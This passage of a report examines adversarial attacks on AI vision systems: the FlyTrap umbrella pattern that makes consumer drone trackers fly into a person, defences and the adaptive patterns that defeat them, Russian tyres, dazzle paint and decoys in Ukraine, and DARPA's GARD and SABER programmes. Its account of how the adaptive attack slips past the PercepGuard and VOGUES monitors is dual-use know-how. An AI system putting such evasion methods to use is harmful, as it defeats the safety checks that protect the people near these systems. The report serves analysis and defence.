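Even a watchful operator would have little time to step in. During one flight, the Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 5.6 metres per second, at which it covers 6 metres in just over a second. The shrunken box was visible on the controller's screen, but the operator would have had to notice it and take over in that time.

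According to Bell, the attack works in various weather and lighting conditions. The flight results give one success rate for each drone and distance, so they do not show how much weather or lighting affects the attack.

### Where the 100 percent comes from

The 100 percent success rate in the paper's introduction comes from a different experiment, a white-box test on a drone the researchers built themselves. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forward along the ground instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and continuing until the reported box had regained its original size.

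Every pattern met the 9-metre criterion in every trial, but a drone that starts 8 metres away already meets it. If the seven starting points were a metre apart, four of them were within 9 metres. The half-metre criterion is more informative. The basic patterns, one for each of four trackers, never brought the drone that close. A version meant to keep working as the drone came nearer brought it within half a metre in all seven trials with each of the two trackers tested. This fits the geometry, in which a constant error makes the drone settle at a new distance and a growing error leads to a collision.

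Carrying the drone by hand removed the effects of momentum and wind, and a person decided when the boxes matched. The experiment also used the same place and person as the videos the researchers had used to design the patterns. It gives good evidence about the tracker's errors on real images but little about flight. The version with the perfect score did not succeed on the commercial drones, where the only pattern that worked was of the basic kind.

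In digital tests on recorded video, unfamiliar scenes weakened the attack. Against known trackers, the improved version averaged 53.6 percent when the person and place were familiar and 34.0 percent when both were new. A simple printed picture made without machine learning scored 36.0 percent in familiar scenes and 12.6 percent in new ones, about two thirds and a little over a third of the improved version's scores.

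Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly for known trackers and may transfer poorly to others. They argue that this limitation matters little because an attacker can buy a drone and reverse engineer its software. That is plausible, but they did not reverse engineer any of the three products. They designed the attack for distances of up to 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones following a person, and saw signs of an effect at 30 or 40 metres in phone footage. They leave longer ranges to future work. They tested the effect of viewing angle only in simulation.

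### Defences

Several research groups have proposed consistency checks, which compare a tracker's output with other evidence and raise an alarm if the two don't match. Xie and colleagues tested three, including PercepGuard and VOGUES. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box has the shape and movement expected of a person. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with the results of a separate person detector and a program that estimates body posture. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers. The last column gives the results for an adaptive attack.

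| Check | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

Adapting the attack lowered its success rate by at most about ten percentage points, and the adapted versions did better than the original against one tracker. They made PercepGuard almost useless. Whether VOGUES is still useful depends on the user. Its alarm sounded about 14 times as often under the adaptive attack as in normal tracking, but a harmless umbrella set it off even more often. Xie and colleagues therefore count the attack as a success, since a drone that stops filming whenever someone opens an umbrella would annoy its owner. A police or military operator might accept those false alarms.

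The third check, VisionGuard, looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion. It missed the attack at every alarm threshold, even those at which normal tracking set it off. The test used only one short simulated flight of each kind, so it is weak evidence about error rates, but the failure has a more general cause. A drone being pulled in moves much like one whose target is walking away, so a check for abrupt motion cannot tell them apart.

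All these tests were digital or simulated. The pattern that fooled the commercial drones was not one of those designed to evade the checks, and no single pattern has yet been shown to do both.

Other known defences are poorly suited to trackers. Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training or certified robustness methods designed for trackers, since such methods mostly address wrong labels, whereas FlyTrap leaves the label right and makes the bounding box wrong. They dismiss one published defence for trackers as too slow, because a tracker that processes fewer images per second is more likely to lose its target. Their conference slides list adversarial training and certified robustness that run fast enough on a drone as future work.

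DroneXL suggests two further remedies. The drone could require a second sensor, such as a depth sensor, to confirm what the camera reports, or it could flag flight paths that make no physical sense. The first addresses the underlying problem, because an independent distance measurement distinguishes a small target from a distant one. However, a second sensor adds weight and cost to a small drone, and the Irvine team did not test this remedy. The second resembles the motion check that failed in the simulator.

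### The makers' response and later work

The researchers informed DJI and HoverAir before they published. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products "are not intended for military purposes". Neither Military.com nor DroneXL reported a reply from HoverAir. In May, DJI (2026) announced that a US security firm had found no critical, high or medium risks in the software, hardware or radio links of two other DJI models after five months of testing. A drone can pass such a test and still be vulnerable to FlyTrap, which misleads the drone with a picture and doesn't need to break into its systems.

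In February DroneXL predicted that someone would demonstrate a similar attack on a military or police drone within six months. The closest result came from Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) in *Banshee*. They made the tracker of a closed industrial-grade drone, whose maker asked not to be named, switch to the wrong target in 60 percent of in-flight trials. Their method was different and required a device attached to the drone.

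*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) examined newer drone trackers on recorded benchmark video. Under attack, the overlap between the tracker's box and the true target collapsed and did not recover. The attack was digital and the tracker's errors could not affect the camera's movement, so the damage built up within the software alone. This weakens the argument from the patch trials that software which fails in most frames will soon find the vehicle again. A detector searches each frame independently, whereas a tracker that has drifted off its target searches the next frame in the wrong place.

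### Consumer trackers and military seekers

A seeker is the sensor and software that guide a missile or an attack drone onto its target. FlyTrap makes a drone approach, which a seeker already does, and the misleading box stays on the umbrella that the target is holding, so a seeker with the same error would probably still hit that person. The target would escape only if the seeker lost it or locked on to something else, and the Irvine team did not try to cause either.

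The attack is more relevant to surveillance drones that hold station, but its benefit to an opponent shrinks with distance. Xie and colleagues mention a police drone with a powerful zoom that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away. An error of a quarter would bring it to 3.6 kilometres, still far beyond the reach of any net. The attack could still affect the tracker at that range, because the zoom might let the camera resolve the pattern.

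The sensor also matters. All three products followed people with ordinary cameras, and in the Dutch tests on military vehicles a pattern made for visible light had almost no effect on infrared detectors. Access also differs, since anyone can buy a DJI Neo and try umbrellas on it, whereas an opponent has to capture a military seeker first. That is possible in a long war but gives fewer chances to practise.

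One pattern worked on drones from two manufacturers even though it was designed without any knowledge of those products, so their closed software did not protect them. This is the finding most likely to carry over to attack drones that lock on to a target by camera, as some in Ukraine do. Those drones also depend on a tracker whose errors affect their flight. The results do not show whether a printed pattern could make one of them miss. Testing that would require flights against vehicles, at a seeker's speed and with its own sensor.

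## Tyres and dazzle paint in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have twice changed the look of their equipment in ways that most observers interpret as attempts to mislead image-recognition software. In August 2023 they were laying old tyres on parked bombers, and in late May 2026 photographs appeared of Russian army lorries painted in black and white stripes. Unlike a printed adversarial patch, neither measure seems to have been optimised against a particular model. Both could still work, because a recogniser may miss an object that looks unlike its training images. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how well either worked.

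### Tyres on parked bombers

The tyres first drew attention at Engels-2, a bomber base about 300 miles (480 kilometres) from the Ukrainian border that Ukraine had repeatedly attacked with long-range drones. The War Zone, a US defence news site, obtained satellite images of at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage and, on some aircraft, along the wings. Photographs later showed tyres on other types, including a Su-34 strike aircraft. The practice continued until at least October 2024, when DroneXL (2024) reported tyres on bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base.

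The images do not show what the tyres were for. Some observers thought they might shield the aircraft from small explosive charges. The War Zone argued they were meant to confuse image-matching seekers, which compare the view from a missile's sensor with stored pictures of its targets. Its main evidence was that the tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, reportedly with an infrared imaging seeker. Ukraine had also received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use such seekers in the last part of their flight. But drones had been attacking the base too, so the timing fits physical protection almost as well.

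In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a panel discussion on AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, and later articles repeated the claim.

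In the published remarks, Moore described the effect of tyres on software to illustrate why soldiers should be able to retrain models themselves, but gave no figures and did not name a model. Moore also did not describe Russian intentions or a missile that missed. Because Moore worked with such software, the remarks are reasonable evidence that tyres confuse some learned recognisers. They are weaker evidence about cruise missiles, whose seekers may match stored pictures without using a trained network.

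### Striped lorries on the supply roads

The lorries appeared during a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply routes. According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Ukraine was striking vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. An operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack on its own, so one person could oversee several drones. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv’s Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* reports dozens of lorries, fuel tankers and military vehicles destroyed on the highways to Crimea.

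According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Defense Express reported a KamAZ lorry with contrasting stripes on 30 May 2026. More photographs soon followed. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes two makes of lorry and two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. The photographs show that some lorries had this paint, but not how many Russia painted, who ordered it, or whether the painted lorries lasted longer than others.

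The purpose of the paint is better documented than that of the tyres, because Russian military bloggers stated it. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, reports that one blogger captioned a photograph "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". But the bloggers are not official spokesmen and may have been guessing from the same pictures as everyone else.

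The paint resembles dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading by eye before firing a torpedo, and bold shapes made that harder without hiding the ship. Software that recognises a lorry does not need those estimates, as Defense Express pointed out. Dazzle's record on warships is therefore a poor guide to how stripes affect such software, and any effect would have a different cause.

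### How an unfamiliar look causes a miss

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. If most of the Russian lorries in its training images are dark green, it learns to rely partly on green paint to identify them, even though a lorry can be any colour.

A simplified detector that adds up evidence shows how this leads to a miss. Suppose that a lorry's outline contributes +2 and its colour and texture +1.5, and that the detector subtracts 2 because most objects beside a road are not military lorries. The total is

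2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5,

which the common formula converts into a confidence of 82 percent. Stripes leave the outline alone, but now colour and texture count slightly against a lorry, at −0.5:

2 − 0.5 − 2 = −0.5.

The system's confidence in the painted lorry falls to 38 percent, below its reporting threshold of 50 percent, so it reports nothing. Whoever painted the lorry did not need to know these numbers. A detector that relied only on the outline would give the painted and unpainted lorries the same score, but real networks combine the outline with other clues, and nobody can tell how by looking at a paint scheme.

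Dazzle paint is a deliberate distribution shift, a change that an opponent makes so that a target no longer resembles the training data. The designer of an adversarial patch, by contrast, uses a model, either the target model or a substitute, to search for the pattern that causes the most errors. A painter without a model is guessing, so the stripes may make the lorry much harder to detect, have no effect or make it easier to detect. But the paint does not depend on one model's internal details, so replacing a detector with another trained on similar pictures might not help, since both training sets would lack striped lorries.

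The closest published evidence on unoptimised patterns comes from the random patterns used as controls in the digital patch tests. Their effect ranged from a large drop in score on car roofs to none on a Humvee. Those patterns covered only part of each vehicle, so the results cannot be applied to painted lorries.

Developers could make a detector less sensitive to paint by training it to accept lorries of every colour, but in Ukraine this would be dangerous because military and civilian vehicles share the roads that Ukraine is attacking. De Cubber says that a military target list has to stay narrow, because a detector trained on military buses must not extend the category to school buses. If colour and markings help distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, a detector that ignores them will make more false alarms on civilian traffic. Using them to protect civilians makes the detector easier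 to mislead with paint.

### Operators, trackers and infrared sensors

The stripes may make lorries easier targets for human operators. Newdick notes that the painted lorries are far more conspicuous than plain green ones, and that on many drones with AI assistance a person still makes the critical decisions. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes.

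However, authorisation does little to prevent missed targets. An operator who watches the video continuously will notice a striped lorry, but one who oversees several drones and waits for the software to flag something may miss it, even when it is in plain view on one of the screens. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026), the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin wrote that remote operators still flew the drones, but it expected AI to take over more of the work.

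The paint is also less likely to help once an operator has selected a target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes drones that store an image of the target and lock on to it. Such a tracker starts from an image that already includes the stripes, and their strong contrast might even make the lorry easier to follow. Newdick likewise presumes that the aim is to avoid detection while a drone is searching on its own. A Russian blogger quoted by Modern Ghana says instead that the paint is meant to defeat the software guiding the Hornet's final approach. That could work if the software keeps checking that its target is a lorry, but public descriptions do not make clear whether it does.

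Infrared sensors are a more serious obstacle to dazzle paint because they record heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the thermal camera is the main detector. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious, saying the result depends on how the software combines the two sensors and whether the paint changes the vehicle's heat signature.

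The Dutch digital tests on military vehicles support Marijan's view, since a visible-light pattern barely affected infrared detection. Unlike paint, tyres are separate objects on top of the aircraft, so they could also alter its infrared image, which may be why The War Zone's explanation involves infrared missiles. Nobody has publicly shown that the tyres had this effect.

### Repainting against retraining

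Todd Humphreys, who heads the Texas laboratory's work on this subject, thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realise but any one design would not work for long. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), he says developers would need to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed". Moore had made the same point about the tyres, arguing that retraining is mostly wasted effort if it takes six months and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day.

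Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of contest with wartime electronic warfare and expect the advantage to go to the side that reacts faster to a failure. Their estimates cover personnel training as well as software.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing that the software is failing | Highly variable |
| Developing a fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Training personnel | Weeks |
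| Distributing a software update | Hours |

Their estimates make Moore's six months look slow, though Moore was describing what happens when users depend on someone else to retrain the model.

A little arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Let *R* be the days a defender needs to notice a new pattern, retrain the model and distribute it, and let *P* be the days between new patterns. If each pattern defeats the old model and every vehicle changes at once, the share of time in which the disguise works is

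$$\text{share} = \min\left(1, \frac{R}{P}\right).$$

A defender who needs one week to notice a new disguise and two weeks to retrain the model has *R* = 21 days. If the opponent repaints every 90 days, the disguise works 23 percent of the time. If the opponent repaints every 21 days or faster, it always works. With Moore's figures, *R* is about 180 days and *P* is one, so the model is always out of date.

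Changing the look of a few bombers overnight is plausible, but repainting a fleet of lorries every three weeks is much harder. The Russian army must apply each new design to every vehicle, while Ukraine can copy one retrained model to all its drones. This favours Ukraine when the disguise is widespread. When only a few lorries have it, Ukraine will collect few pictures of them for retraining, but the Russian army will also gain little from the disguise.

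Developers may not have to wait for thousands of real pictures. Newdick notes that they can train models quickly in digital environments. Adding stripes to existing pictures of lorries is a simple way to do this. Zhang and colleagues think defenders can often trivially update a model against a specific attack once they have found it, so an attack may work only once. Training on stripes and swirls may still not prepare a detector for a third design. Van Etten's patch detector, for example, almost entirely missed two patches that looked unlike its training examples.

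Stripes also shorten the least predictable step in the table because people can see them, and photographs of striped lorries were on social media within days. But the photographs show only that Russia has changed something. Ukraine would have to run its software on footage in which people have already marked the lorries to find out whether the software misses them. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics.

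Ukraine could also train a detector to look for the stripes. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these lorries, so a match would identify a hostile vehicle by default. Van Etten's experiment again offers some support, since his detector found patches more easily than another detector found unpatched vehicles. Marijan objects that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Russia could also paint stripes on worthless objects to use them as decoys.

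### Claims without measurements

Public assessments of the paint are mostly negative, but none is based on a controlled test. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander has good reason to say this whether or not it is true. He may also have been thinking of manually steered drones, for which the paint hardly matters.

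Some Russian commentators were equally dismissive. The pro-war Telegram channel Two Majors came closest to a test, saying that the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok had easily identified both the lorry and its camouflage, according to the Belarusian news site Charter97 (2026). These are large general-purpose systems that run in data centres, and the channel presumably gave them clear photographs. A detector on a cheap drone is much smaller and has to find a lorry in a wide view from the air. The channel also asserted that the Hornet's software could identify the lorries, but did not report testing it.

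Footage from the war could not easily show whether the paint works. A video of a drone hitting a striped lorry would prove that the paint sometimes fails, but a lorry that the software missed leaves no video to publish. Changes in Russian losses would be just as hard to interpret, because by 11 June convoys were also travelling with armed escorts against the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones now have Russian convoys riding out with four gun trucks* (2026).

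Recognition software also fails without any camouflage, so a single miss is weak evidence that paint worked. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years still called the technology "raw".

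A useful test would be to fly the same drone over the same lorry with and without stripes, at several heights and with both kinds of camera, and count how often the software detects the lorry. If the software finds a plain lorry on 60 percent of passes and a striped one on 40 percent, the test would need roughly 100 independent passes over each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Either army could run such a test with vehicles it already has, and both have reasons to keep the result secret.

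## Decoys and the cost of false alarms

Decoys cause false alarms, whereas tyres and stripes may make software miss a real vehicle. Enough false alarms can make the true reports hard to find. Armies used decoys long before target recognition software existed, and both sides in Ukraine use them today. Nearly all the public evidence is about decoys that fooled people or air defence radars. Nobody seems to have published a test of how often a learned recogniser mistakes a decoy for a real target.

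### How a decoy misleads software

A detector scores how closely part of an image resembles its training images of a class. A good replica of a missile launcher does resemble them, so the detector gives it a high score, as its developers trained it to do. Training can remove some of the quirks that adversarial patches exploit in a particular network. But a decoy copies the appearance the detector uses to identify the class, so a detector that recognises launchers better by their shape may accept more replicas.

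An analyst can use knowledge that is not in the image. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Без права на ошибку* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper, describes a drone operator who knows that only two of the several apparent targets on the screen are real. The newspaper has an interest in praising Russian operators, but the skill is plausible. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, writes that in 1999 the Serbian army placed some inflatable decoys, including bridges, where there were no roads or infrastructure. An analyst will question a bridge with no road leading to it, but a detector that processes only the image of the bridge cannot take the missing road into account.

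Decoys fool people too. According to Robitaille, one misled a helicopter pilot from 200 metres in a 1987 NATO exercise. But an analyst who learns that yesterday's launcher was inflatable can warn colleagues and look more closely at the next one, while identical software on hundreds of drones repeats the error until someone retrains it. Doubt, however, slows only people. Viktor Talanov, who makes inflatable decoys in Ukraine, told UNITED24 Media that an operator who rightly suspects a decoy still loses something by being unsure.

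### Who counted the decoys

Russia launches unarmed decoy drones alongside its armed Shahed attack drones so that Ukraine wastes interceptors on them. Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*, quotes air force spokesman Colonel Yurii Ihnat as saying that half of all drones launched are decoys. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys 40% Decoy Drones to Exhaust Ukrainian Air Defenses* cites 40 percent from the same spokesman. After Russia launched 728 drones in one night in July 2025, another Ukrainian official said that most were decoys and that the share was usually above half, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys* (2025).

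All three counts come from Ukrainian officials and concern decoys meant for air defences, so they are not evidence about image recognition. They do show why decoys are cost-effective. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) puts the price of a Russian decoy drone below $10,000 and that of a Western interceptor missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

Figures for replicas on the ground are much poorer. In May 2025 Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Ukrainian Patriot air defence systems, and later that year as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US Army air defence officers, conclude from these numbers in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that Ukraine's decoys work. Some Russian claims must be false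 if each one meant a whole battery, but that doesn't prove decoys were the reason, because Russia may have exaggerated or counted single launchers. Russian videos are better evidence. Stars and Stripes (2026), summarising the officers' article, says Russian forces posted videos celebrating the destruction of Patriots that turned out, on closer inspection, to be decoys.

In November 2026 several outlets reported on Russian imports of inflatable tanks and aircraft. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) put their value at about €110 million, citing the trade-data platform Import Genius. InternetUA's *РФ закупила в Китаї надувних макетів військової техніки на $120 млн* (2026) is more careful, describing about $120 million of Chinese goods under a customs code that makers of inflatable decoys use but that other goods may share. The total doesn't show how many decoys were bought,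 because reported unit prices differ widely. At the €30,000 to €150,000 that Robitaille gives for a conventional decoy, €110 million would buy about 700 to 3,700. At the "few hundred dollars" in the headline of *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026), it would buy hundreds of thousands.

Some decoys may already be aimed at software. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes roadside positions where uniformed mannequins imitate the teams that shoot at drones. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published footage of them, thought they were probably meant to counter drones that select their own targets. The analysts offered no evidence that the decoys worked, and the mannequins might equally be meant for human operators. Chinese military writing more explicitly treats an opponent's AI as a set of targets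 and aims to trick sensors and models into misidentifying what they record, according to Defense One (2025).

### The US debate on cheap decoys

Alexander and Burlison argue for medium-fidelity decoys, which look real to a reconnaissance drone at altitude but not from close up. In Ukraine, jamming and air defences push both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, so a decoy needs less detail. Even a decoy that is recognised once someone studies the footage has delayed the attack and given the real unit time to fire or move. The officers want the US Army to let battery and battalion commanders use such decoys. Patriot units have no decoy equipment, and a battery needs approval from a division or corps commander to use decoys. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* calls for whole deception units, and Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) calls for training small units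 in deception.

Robitaille thinks simple visual decoys are losing their value. Image recognition can detect wrong textures, shadows and proportions, radar software can distinguish replicas from real equipment by their echoes, and many decoys do not give off heat like a real vehicle. These are claims about what such systems can do in principle, and Robitaille gives no error rates.

Neither side has tested a recogniser, and the Patriot decoys fooled a targeting process run by people. The argument about resolution should still apply to software, because no detector can recover details missing from the image. Robitaille's argument is stronger for sharp images, which an army with good satellites and aircraft can collect more often than Russia can over Ukraine.

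One of Maurin's criteria for a worthwhile decoy is that the opponent spends more to attack it than the owner spent to make it. A €30,000 replica that absorbs a $6,000 Hornet attack drone fails this criterion unless the delay was worth the difference. Cheap attack drones therefore favour very cheap decoys, which supports the two officers' view.

### What decoys do to the reports

Suppose that software screens 10,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. With a recall of 90 percent it reports 18 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent it also reports about 100 of the 9,980 other objects. Of its 118 reports, 15 percent are right. Now the opponent adds 100 decoys and the software accepts 80. Only 18 of 198 reports are right, or 9 percent. In general,

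$$\text{precision} = \frac{rT}{rT + fN + aD},$$

where *T*, *N* and *D* are the numbers of real targets, ordinary objects and decoys, and *r*, *f* and *a* are the shares of each that the software reports. A hundred decoys produce almost as many false reports as 9,980 ordinary objects, because *a* is 80 times as large as *f*.

The usual remedy for false alarms is to raise the reporting threshold. Suppose a higher threshold reports only 12 of the real targets but cuts ordinary false alarms to 10. Decoys score nearly as high as real targets, so assume it still reports 50 of them.

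| Setting | Real targets reported | Ordinary objects reported | Decoys reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no decoys | 18 | 100 | 0 | 15% |
| Normal, 100 decoys | 18 | 100 | 80 | 9% |
| Strict, no decoys | 12 | 10 | 0 | 55% |
| Strict, 100 decoys | 12 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

Decoys degrade the better-tuned system most. They cut the share of correct reports by about two fifths at the normal setting and by more than two thirds at the strict one.

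False alarms cause misses when reviewers don't have time to check every report. Suppose a team can check 118 reports a day, just enough without decoys, and takes them in random order. If decoys raise the total to 198, the team sees on average about 11 of the 18 real targets reported. The software still finds 90 percent of all targets, but the team confirms only about 54 percent. More reviewers would solve only part of the problem. If they checked every report and rejected all the ordinary false alarms but only half of the decoys, they would approve 18 real targets and 40 decoys, so 31 percent of the approved targets would be real.

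A weapon that attacks whatever its software reports would need 198 attacks to hit the 18 real targets, or 11 for each, compared with 6.6 without decoys. At $6,000 per drone, the cost per real target rises from about $39,000 to $66,000, which is still a low price for destroying a tank. The 100 ordinary false alarms, which would occur even without decoys, do more serious harm because on a public road they could be civilian vehicles.

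The software's reports are more likely to be correct if people first send the weapon to a small area where they expect a military unit. Among 5 real targets, 5 decoys and 90 other objects, 48 percent of the same software's reports would be correct, or 83 percent without the decoys. All these figures depend on assumed rates, and the assumed false alarm rate of 1 percent may be too low for unfamiliar terrain. In a test for civilian search and rescue under trees, *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) ran detectors on images with nobody in them, and one detector reported about 21 people per image.

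### The missing test, and learning from decoys

In his article, Maurin calls the effect of decoys on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", a notable concession from the founder of a company that develops decoys. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

An army could run a simple experiment to measure *a* in the formula above, the share of replicas that the software reports. It could fly one drone over real vehicles, replicas of them and empty ground at several heights, and record how often the software reports each. Without this measurement, nobody outside the armed forces can say whether 80 percent is a fair guess.

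Zhang and colleagues point out that false reports caused by decoys also benefit the defender, who can immediately use them as training data to teach the software to tell decoys from real targets. Maurin similarly expects a new decoy to work best on first exposure, before developers have confirmed examples of it.

Retraining a detector to reject decoys depends on someone discovering which objects were decoys and labeling them correctly. According to Stars and Stripes, Ukrainian decoys tended to leave Russian forces believing that their attack had succeeded. If such strikes are labeled as destroyed Patriots in the training data, retraining will make the software more likely to mistake decoys for real launchers. Even with correct labels, a detector trained to reject replicas will also reject some real launchers, because good replicas look like the real thing in low-resolution video.

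### Combining sensors

RAND's main proposed defence against attacks on recognisers is to combine cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. This is a good defence against printed patterns, because the attacks known when the team wrote worked on only one kind of sensor at a time. Decoys are harder to defend against, since RAND says deception is possible against all three.

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. In this example, the second sensor has the same 90 percent recall and 1 percent false alarm rate as the earlier camera, and the two make errors independently. The second sensor classifies as targets 10 percent of the decoys that resemble targets only on camera and 80 percent of those that imitate both signatures.

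| Rule | Real targets reported | Ordinary objects reported | Decoys reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 18 | 100 | 80 | 9% |
| Both must agree, camera-only decoys | 16 | 1 | 8 | 64% |
| Both must agree, two-sensor decoys | 16 | 1 | 64 | 20% |
| Either is enough, camera-only decoys | 20 | 199 | 82 | 7% |

Requiring two sensors to agree removes nearly all ordinary false alarms and most simple decoys, but it also lets an opponent hide a vehicle by defeating only one sensor. Accepting a detection from either sensor makes it harder to hide a vehicle but easier to use decoys. A majority vote among three sensors forces the opponent to mislead two of them, whether to hide a vehicle or to pass off a decoy, which is probably why it is the obvious rule to try.

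The Uber crash, which Zhang and colleagues use to warn against such a vote, suggests that the table's figures are too optimistic. An unusual case for one sensor can be unusual for another, so the errors are not independent. Their account also shows that the car hardly combined its sensors, and seems to have relied on whichever had the latest detection. The camera detected the pedestrian only two seconds before the impact, and whenever the software labelled an object "other", it predicted that the object would stay still. The crash is therefore better evidence about discarded information than about voting. US accident investigators reported that Uber's later software, which kept an object's past positions when its label changed, would have prevented the collision.

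Decoys that imitate more than one signature are already on sale. Brüggmann reports that the inflatables Russia buys can copy the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar, and Robitaille describes a commercial replica of a rocket launcher with a similar radar and heat signature. Neither gives test results. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in Germany in which soldiers paired inflatable guns with false radio signals. An opponent who looked for guns and listened for their signals would find both, but the article doesn't report how many of the decoys drew fire.

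Radio signals may also be the weakest of RAND's three sources. In RAND's tests, ordinary static cut the share of speakers that software identified correctly from 82 to 56 percent. According to the two US officers, Ukrainian Patriot units also strictly limit their own emissions, so a lack of emissions doesn't identify a decoy.

*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies another check, software that compares the label a camera gives a vessel with how the vessel moves, in order to expose disguised drone boats. In its tests of the camera alone, when the attacker knew the detector, a pattern on the hull made two detectors miss 18 and 23 percent of the boats they had previously found. None of 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless, but the attempts reused a few dozen images, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent attempts would be. The tests still suggest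 a limit of the method, because a missed boat has no label to compare with its motion.

On land, keeping a record of each object, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, could help in the same way, because a launcher that has not moved or fired for a week may be a decoy. But real launchers also stand still, and Ukrainian crews move their decoys and tend them after strikes. Watching long enough to tell them apart delays the attack, which is one reason for using decoys.

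## GARD and SABER, two US programmes to build and test defences

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run two programmes on attacks against learned models. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), announced in February 2019, paid researchers to build defences and public tools for testing them. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), announced in March 2025, sends teams of attackers against autonomous vehicles and drones that the military could soon use. A GARD-funded team built a defence that performed well in the team's own tests. SABER has no public results yet.

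### GARD's aims and targets

When DARPA planned GARD, a typical defence stopped one known attack and failed against others. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called for defences against the many attacks possible in a given situation. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), listed three objectives: a theory of why models are vulnerable, general methods of defence, and a testbed with realistic scenarios. Over four years, the teams were to move from single sensors to several cameras, and then to mixed inputs such as video with sound.

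DARPA also set numerical targets. Let *N* be a model's accuracy without an attack and *P* its accuracy under attack with no defence. *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defence, and *B* the accuracy under attack with an established one, such as adversarial training. The two main scores are

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P}, \qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}.$$

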